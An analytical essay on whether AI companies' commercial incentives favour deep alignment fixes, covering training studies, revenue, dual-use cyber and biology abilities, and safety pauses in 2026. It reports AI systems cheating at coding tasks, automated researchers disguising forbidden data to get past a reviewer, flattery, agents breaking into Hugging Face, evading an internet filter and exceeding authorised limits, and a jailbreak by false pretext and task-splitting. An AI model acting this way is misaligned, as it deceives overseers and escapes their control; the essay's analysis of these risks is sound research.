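If cheating at programming can make a model behave worse in general, good conduct might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used a language model to write conversations that each call for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants brighter lights on a fleet of 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet's software just for appearances.

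The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning material with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary material alone. They then varied what went into the 5%.

| What made up the 5% | What the researchers tested | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, with rewards for good traits | 53 independently built evaluations | Better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points |
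| Health only, with rewards for good traits | 19 evaluations unrelated to health | Better on 17, with an average gain of 11.3 points |
| All fields except health and science, with rewards for good traits | Health and mental-health evaluations | Gains similar to those from training on all fields |
| All fields, with rewards for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant gain on any |

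The experiment with health conversations is the best evidence that training changed something general. A model trained only on medical questions became less likely to cheat at programming. On coding tasks that had no honest solution, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so the tendency to cheat weakened considerably but did not disappear.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the new model had scored well by refusing to answer. It did refuse more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations against 13.2% for the comparison model. But when they counted only the questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Of the 53 evaluations in the main comparison, 30 showed a statistically significant gain and three showed a significant loss.

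To check for evaluation awareness, the researchers looked at 16 evaluations whose prompts came from ordinary users of OpenAI's products. A model would have trouble recognising these as tests. The new model did better on 14 of them, which is hard to explain if it had merely learned to spot tests. But the average gain was only 3.6 points, well below the average for all 53 evaluations. Artificial tests may have exaggerated the improvement, or the comparison model may already have done fairly well on real requests. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that evaluation awareness may have played some part.

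They also tried to undo the training. When they instructed each model to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. When they instead trained models to give harmful medical advice, a general measure of alignment fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and by 0.08 in the model with the beneficial training. Part of that difference may come from reinforcement learning of any kind, because the two models differed in more than the 5%.

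The researchers hoped that many kinds of misbehavior share a cause, so that treating it would treat them all. They found some support for this in OpenAI's earlier models. Models that did well on one alignment evaluation tended to do well on others, but the average correlation was only about 0.11. A single strong cause would have produced a much higher correlation, unless the tests measured it very poorly.

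Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took the opposite approach and treated ten faults mostly one at a time. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five copies of an AI researcher based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model, compared results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The copies could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the questions.

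The scoring made it hard for a method to succeed by fixing only part of a problem. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

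Three tests checked whether the fixes generalized. On a benchmark the AI researchers did not know about, models trained with the leading method for each of the ten faults did better than the untrained model. The gains from selected methods also held in models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The third test used Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in invented scenarios over several turns of conversation, and found less misbehavior for almost every fault and length of audit. Nobody had used Petri's results to choose these methods, so this test was fairly independent.

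When the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise. This is direct evidence for the worry about visible faults, since a developer who trains against a single measure may improve little else. But it also suggests that developers could address the problem by measuring the same fault in several ways.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The AI cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150 an hour.

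In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had about 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is weaker evidence than the work on small models that such training removes the causes of misbehavior, because the score came from the same kind of Petri audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results.

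In 39 of 1,601 attempts, Chen and colleagues found that the AI systems doing the research had cheated. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it disguised forbidden training data to get past an automated reviewer. None of the methods the paper reports came from an attempt the monitor had flagged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trying harder to escape detection might manipulate the evaluations themselves.

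They also limit their claim to faults that somebody can already measure. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that many alignment research tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. A company could then be confident that its next model was aligned when it wasn't, even if none of the AIs had tried to sabotage the research.

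Differences in the breadth of training help reconcile the encouraging and discouraging experiments. Fixes tended to be narrow when training was narrow, as when RLHF on chats left an agent's misconduct in place or when the AI researchers worked from one benchmark. Fixes spread further when developers used several measures of a fault, varied situations or rewards for a general trait. The health experiment is a partial exception, since its conversations covered only one field but rewarded broad traits such as truthfulness.

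Even the broadest of these studies tested models in situations that researchers could set up safely. That excludes the situation Cotra was concerned about, in which an AI really could take control and keep it. She also argued that good generalisation might not help there. A model that generalises well from honesty training will be honest in new settings, but a model that has learned to seek reward may generalise just as well and pursue reward by any new means available. The experiments make it more plausible than it was in 2022 that a model would learn honesty, but they don't show whether a much more capable model would learn that or learn to seek reward.

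### Whether customers pay for the deeper fix

A university or government laboratory with no profit motive would have the same problem if it trained its model against one benchmark. Commercial incentives matter if they lead developers to choose narrow fixes when they could have chosen broader ones.

The record of public failures is better evidence of how quickly companies made repairs than of why they chose those repairs. OpenAI says it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter people after trial users responded well, although some expert testers had thought the model's behavior slightly off. This is good evidence that customers' approval can outweigh a doubt that is harder to measure, but it concerns how the fault reached the public rather than how thoroughly OpenAI repaired it.

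The clearest example of an inadequate repair is the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents got past OpenAI's repairs a day after it restarted the tests. OpenAI's staff may have been in a hurry, but the published accounts don't establish that a release date or a customer's complaint influenced the decision to restart. The claim that commercial pressure favours shallow fixes is therefore mostly an inference from incentives. A patch is cheaper and faster than research into causes, and customers can't tell the difference when it arrives.

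They may be able to tell a few months later, which gives companies a reason to look for the underlying cause. Suppose a patch costs $1 million and a thorough repair costs $10 million. Each time the fault returns in a new form, the company pays for another $1 million patch and loses $2 million in business. If the fault returns four times, patching costs the company $13 million in total, more than the thorough repair. Faults are especially likely to recur in agents, because agents encounter too many different situations for a developer to patch every fault in advance.

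This incentive covers some faults that matter for catastrophic risk. Customers dislike agents that cheat on programming tasks, and the Anthropic experiment suggests that preventing the cheating can also prevent sabotage and deception that customers would never have noticed. But customers won't complain about a fault that appears only where nobody checks, so patching the visible behavior remains cheaper for the company than removing the cause, however long it waits.

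A broader fix may also be less expensive than the example assumes. The beneficial conversations in OpenAI's experiment made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning material, and the resulting model was better at ordinary work, solving 30.5% of the problems in a difficult software engineering test, against 23.4% for the comparison model. Here the alignment tax looks negative, as it did for InstructGPT. The main drawback for customers was that the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%, which would mean 12,000 more refusals a day for a service that handles a million requests a day.

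The same study gives a reason to doubt that the market will produce such fixes automatically. The improvements in alignment appeared when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits themselves, but not when they kept the conversations and rewarded helpfulness and following instructions, which is close to what customers ask for. However, OpenAI chose to pay for this research, so a company can have reasons to do such work.

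Customers could also protect themselves by checking what their agents do. The commenter who doubted Karnofsky's story thought they would, since a business can keep records of an agent's actions and a bank will notice if somebody robs it. The commenter also suggested separating the AI that makes a plan from the system that carries it out, so that a person can reject a plan that involves theft. Karnofsky saw some hope in such measures but worried that businesses would be constantly tempted to skip them as AI improved. As long as agents often fail, a business has to check their work to get usable results. He expects that more reliable agents will seem to do every task well, so the business will never see a reason to slow them down.

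## Whether the capabilities that earn revenue are also the dangerous ones

The risk of catastrophe could rise even if developers removed every hidden fault and each model did exactly what its user asked. Some users want to do harm, and an obedient model would help them as readily as it helps everyone else. It could also help developers build stronger models faster, until people could no longer check them.

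Suppose 10 million people use a coding agent, and one in a million of them wants to break into a hospital's network. If the agent gives each of those ten attackers a 1% chance of success a year, hospitals can expect one successful attack every ten years. If an improved agent raises the chance to 5%, they can expect one every two years. The improvement gives honest customers a better product, but it also makes successful attacks five times as frequent, even though the agent is no less obedient.

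The overlap between profitable and dangerous capabilities matters less when a developer can remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. A chatbot can explain photosynthesis without being able to explain how to make nerve gas, so a developer could remove the second ability and lose almost no sales. But an agent that repairs security flaws has to be able to find them, and attackers can use that same ability.

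### Where the money comes from

Anthropic has published audited accounts. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so outsiders rely on revenue figures from its executives and from unnamed people who talk to reporters. Those figures are usually annualised, which means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, that is well above what it earned over the past year.

| | Figure | Basis |
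|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $6 billion, annualised | Company statement |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion, annualised | Company statement |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | $50 billion or nearly $70 billion, annualised | Unnamed sources |

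The two figures for OpenAI in 2026 conflict. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI was close to $70 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites an October Reuters report in which a source said OpenAI had told investors that it was at $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The sources may have been counting different things. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

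Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and Daily Sabah attributes the growth to the company's early focus on training its models to write code. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts revenue at $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second. It suggests that the slower growth in the third quarter might mean demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is nearly saturated.

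Claude Code was bringing in more than $1 billion a year by December 2025, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. In February 2026 Anthropic put the figure above $2.5 billion, about 18% of its $14 billion total. Coding earns Anthropic more than this, because other businesses also pay to use Claude in their own coding tools. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that corporate users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average.

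Coding therefore brings in a lot of revenue, though nobody outside the company can say exactly how much. None of these figures separates security work from ordinary programming, and neither company appears to have published a figure for biology. AI research differs from these areas because the developers themselves are among the heaviest users of models for it.

### Software and cyberattacks

To repair a security flaw, an agent has to read the program, notice that some unusual input would let an outsider take control, and often write an attack to confirm it. An attacker follows the same steps but skips the repair. A model that gets better at understanding large programs will therefore get better at finding and exploiting flaws, even if nobody trains it to hack.

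In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at four to six points in each attack. The operators told Claude that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless.

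The spies lied about who they were, and Claude did what a legitimate security tester might have asked, so the operation didn't require Claude to be misaligned. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which hampered the spies. The same unreliability annoys customers, so a more accurate Claude Code would have served both groups better. This account comes only from Anthropic, which had some interest in showing how capable its product was and how closely it watched for abuse.

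In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It offered the model only to selected companies and research partners, through Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in important software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could have beaten an alert security team.

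Two months later Anthropic released two successors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 remained restricted to Glasswing participants, while anyone could use Fable 5. If a Fable user raised a sensitive topic in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead. The older model also took over in cases of distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers, and this safeguard protects Anthropic's sales more directly than it protects the public.

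### The June 2026 export restriction

The release lasted only a few days. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

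The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials described the method to the company only verbally. Anthropic summarised it as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Programmers pay coding agents to find flaws in code. Anthropic called the flaws in this case minor and already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a special trick. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

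According to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*, dozens of security executives also signed a letter that called the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, argued that removing such models hurts defenders as well as attackers. Wysopal co-founded Veracode, which sells software security testing, so he knows the work well and has customers who do it.

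The government may have had better evidence than it revealed. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over how dangerous the flaw was and over the motives of Amazon, which apparently raised the alarm. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also competes with it in selling AI models. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department lifted the restriction without ever explaining it, and that access was back by 1 July.

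The episode is poor evidence about how dangerous Fable was, but it shows how hard it is for a regulator to restrict an offensive ability without banning a product. It is also poor evidence of what such a ban would cost. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter more than doubled even though its newest models were unavailable for the last 18 days, but customers had had access to those models for less than a week and could still use all the older ones.

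### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI ranks dangerous abilities in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for when a model needs stronger safeguards. "High" marks a serious increase in existing risks, and "Critical" marks a new and more severe kind of risk. In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, then unreleased, and could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity from the same evaluations, as one would expect if the two abilities grow together.

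By September OpenAI was confident enough to name Astra its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) uses this term for a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A company with thousands of old programs to secure would pay a great deal for a model that can do this.

OpenAI sells Astra in tiers. The general public gets a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In tests designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

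The share of requests that get through falls from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold improvement. But Astra is also more capable than the older model. If a request that gets through is now more than five times as useful to an attacker, the total help available to attackers has gone up.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

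1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a safeguard that stops one version of a request will often stop the next, and OpenAI can close the account of a user who keeps asking. But someone who finds a method that works can reuse and share it.

### Biology

Drug companies and laboratories want a model that can plan an experiment, explain why a cell culture died or suggest a change to a protein. Somebody making a biological weapon would want the same help. But in biology, more of the dangerous knowledge is specialised than in software. Most paying customers never need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, so a developer can refuse such requests without losing much business. Some vaccine researchers who do need to know would have to apply for special access.

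OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a model that can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Its Critical threshold includes a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The company has applied High safeguards as a precaution since it released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without proof that novices could succeed.

Anthropic tightened its protections two months earlier, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. The company has a higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

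*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the best test of whether a model helps novices in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic code.

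About four participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that even a doubling of the success rate could easily have been due to chance. The trial therefore rules out that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

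There were some signs of a smaller effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

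Newer models could help more, and no published trial of this kind has tested a model from 2026. The participants were also novices, whereas Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerns attackers who already have money and skilled staff. These attackers might need advice on only one difficult step, which is the kind of help an expert assistant gives a drug company.

### AI that speeds up AI research

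Software that writes other software is useful to nearly every business, especially one that makes AI. Anthropic uses each Claude to help build the next, which it calls "closing the loop". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude's work there already includes running experiments, preparing training data and carrying out safety audits. The danger is that models might improve faster than anyone could test them. CBS News reports a further concern from the company's filing, that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and be hard to detect.

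Anthropic discloses its own use of Claude in some detail. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in April 2026 the value of this use, at customer prices, overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding share awards. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about every month. These figures measure how much Claude the company uses and don't show how much its research has improved.

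Anthropic's figures on code, which also serve as advertising for Claude Code, have the same weakness. The company reported in its filing that its engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September. Infobae points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of the code that was used unchanged, and that no outsider has verified such figures.

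Even if the code were all good, research wouldn't go 45 times as fast. If coding takes up a share c of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − c + c / k)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and Claude makes it 45 times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. The other 60%, which is spent choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, takes as long as before. If Claude could do most of that work too, so that 90% of the original time shrank by the same factor, the project would go about eight times as fast. The danger therefore depends more on how much of the remaining work Claude can take over than on how much code it writes.

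In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

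Outside tests give a more mixed picture. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results. The sample is very small, but the result fits the formula because the agents had taken over the coding but not the judgment.

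People may also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and METR had trouble repeating the trial because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. But the gap between perceived and measured speed is a reason for caution about any company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own work.

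In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might be about to reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) notes that this forecast is about future models, not current ones. The data that would show such an acceleration arrive late, so the company might recognise it only after it had happened. Anthropic doesn't expect that it could safely let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and is considering changes to its policy to keep people in charge.

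### Defenders who buy the same tools

A common reply is that honest customers vastly outnumber attackers and can use the same abilities to protect themselves. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws. The maker has the original code and plenty of computing power, so its AI agent finds 80 of them. An attacker with less access to the code and less computing power finds 20. If the two searches are independent and the maker repairs everything it finds, about four of the attacker's 20 flaws remain.

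But patches protect only the people who install them. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers still has all 20 usable flaws, and may be worse off, because attackers can study the patches to find the flaws. Early access helps defenders most when they can act on it quickly. Project Glasswing gave large technology companies early access, but it could not install updates for everyone who uses their software.

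Restrictions can also hinder defence, as Hugging Face found when commercial AI tools refused to help it analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. The reply is therefore strong in cybersecurity, where a developer that withheld its model from everyone would leave unfixed some flaws that an attacker with another model might find.

The argument that the same capabilities also help defenders is weaker in biology, where defences have to work on human bodies. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of others, which takes much longer than sending out a software update.

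In AI research, the equivalent of a defender is a safety researcher who uses the same agents to check and correct new models. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found fixes for ten known faults. But a company that doubled the speed of both its safety and capability research would do the same amount of safety work for each advance as before, and would have half the time to notice that something had gone wrong.

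### Restricted access as a premium product

A developer can restrict a model and still earn revenue from it. Anthropic initially gave Glasswing participants free credits, then priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Opus 4.6, its best generally available model.

Suppose a developer could earn $400 million by selling a model to everybody without restrictions, but only $200 million by selling it to 100 approved organisations at $2 million each. If it sold the full model to those organisations and a version without the dangerous abilities to the public, the public version might earn another $380 million. The total would be $580 million, so the cautious plan would also be the most profitable.

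This works only if the public version is nearly as good for ordinary customers and competitors don't sell the dangerous abilities to everyone for less. In June, Anthropic complained that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, which suggests that a premium might disappear quickly.

A high price also doesn't keep out the most capable attackers. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had a government's money. A developer therefore has to check who its customers are, and it loses a sale each time it turns one away. In the example, adding 100 organisations to the approved list would bring in up to another $200 million. The developer would collect that money, while outsiders would bear most of the risk that one of the new organisations was careless or working for somebody else. Tiered access therefore gives a company a reason to build a restricted version and then to keep loosening the restriction.

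### Blocking a narrow set of uses

Safeguards might reduce revenue only slightly if they affect few conversations. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated after the launch of Astra. Most customers could not use Astra's advanced cyber abilities, so if the report is right, people bought it mainly for other things. The claim comes through an unnamed source from a company that was raising money, but it is some of the best evidence that a developer can withhold a dangerous ability and still sell the model.

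Safeguards disrupt some customers more than the averages suggest. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work is unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that people using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may be able to review the flagged action, but a task sent from a customer's own software will stop. A business would mind having an agent's overnight work stopped much more than a chatbot user would mind one refusal.

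Anthropic seems to have noticed its customers' annoyance. When it released new models in September 2026, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) called this commercially friendly and contrasted it with OpenAI's warnings about Astra.

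A safeguard can intervene less often without protecting less. Suppose the old safeguard intervened on 1,000 requests, only 20 of which were dangerous. A better one could intervene on 150 and still catch all 20, which would please customers without putting the public at greater risk. A safeguard that was merely less strict could also intervene on 150 but miss half of the dangerous requests. Customers would be equally satisfied with either, so the company can't tell from sales which one it has built.

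In biology and much of cybersecurity, developers can probably withhold the most dangerous abilities without losing most of their revenue, though customers push them to withhold less. These safeguards all limit what customers can do with a model. When the dangerous use is speeding up AI research, the user is the developer itself, so there is no small group of outsiders to refuse. Zvi reads the filing as showing that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company believes it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

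## What AI companies do when caution costs them revenue

When a developer uses its own models to build better ones, caution means restricting its own work rather than refusing a customer, and it may fall behind if its rivals don't do the same. How companies act in that position is better evidence of their incentives than the safety measures they adopt when little is at stake. If markets underpay for preventing catastrophe, we would expect companies to rarely give up much unless forced to. If the safer AI is also the better product, we would expect them to often choose caution without waiting for an accident. If the truth is somewhere in between, we would expect caution to increase after visible failures and then fade.

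Telling these apart requires knowing what a company gave up, whether it acted after an incident or outside pressure, and whether its caution depended on what rivals did.

### OpenAI's promises of 2023 and 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This appeared to be a real sacrifice, since no accident had prompted it and few customers would have noticed the results. But if OpenAI's total computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

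OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so some of the work continued, but nobody outside the company could check how much.

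In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose a safeguard stops 100 attackers a year and costs $500 million in sales. If a rival then helps 90 of those attackers, the safeguard stops only 10, at the same cost. But if every developer has a clause like this, the least careful company can weaken everyone's standards.

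### Two decisions in February 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. It dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to reports including Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The company said it would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk.

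The change cost Anthropic no revenue. It removed a commitment that would have become expensive with several rivals close behind, which the company now expected. The prisoner's dilemma between developers predicts this behavior, and the rewrite is the strongest single piece of evidence for it because Anthropic had staked more of its reputation on caution than any competitor had.

In the same month, Anthropic made a choice that is much harder to explain by profit. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that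 a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and has told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

In this case, Anthropic held its position despite outside pressure to be less cautious, without waiting for rivals to do the same. The people most at risk from surveillance and autonomous weapons aren't its customers. The refusal may still have helped it commercially by attracting staff and buyers who distrust the government.

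Anthropic risked losing one very large customer by refusing the Pentagon, but a pause in training would have risked losing every customer, since any of them could move to a better model. It kept its limit on what customers may do and dropped its promise to limit its own pace, which suggests that even a company willing to lose revenue for its principles will accept only a limited loss.

### The pauses after the break-in

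After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed down several times. On 7 August it said it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later.

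Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. A month earlier, it had discovered break-ins by its own models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training for a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. This delay is a better example of voluntary caution than the pauses, because no publicly known theft seems to have prompted it. But Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to protect its most valuable property.

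OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on the 20th an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

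A few days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, OpenAI did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Supporters of the convergence view can cite GPT-6.1 Astra as their best case. OpenAI itself found a fault that any business buying an agent would object to, and gave up a launch because of it. But it made that decision two months after the public break-in at Hugging Face, when a Senate subcommittee and several states were already asking questions. A break-in by a newly released model would have damaged OpenAI far more in October than before that attack. The company may have given up the launch because it had come to care more about safety, or because the same fault could now do it more harm.

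OpenAI hasn't said what the delays cost, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough guess at the cost of a one-month delay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% above the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is growth of about 14% a month. If the same growth had come a month later, revenue for the quarter would have been about 12%, or roughly $2 billion, lower. The true cost of delaying one model for a month is probably smaller, because customers would have kept using the older models in the meantime.

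### The call to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Moran, he argued that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did.

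Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

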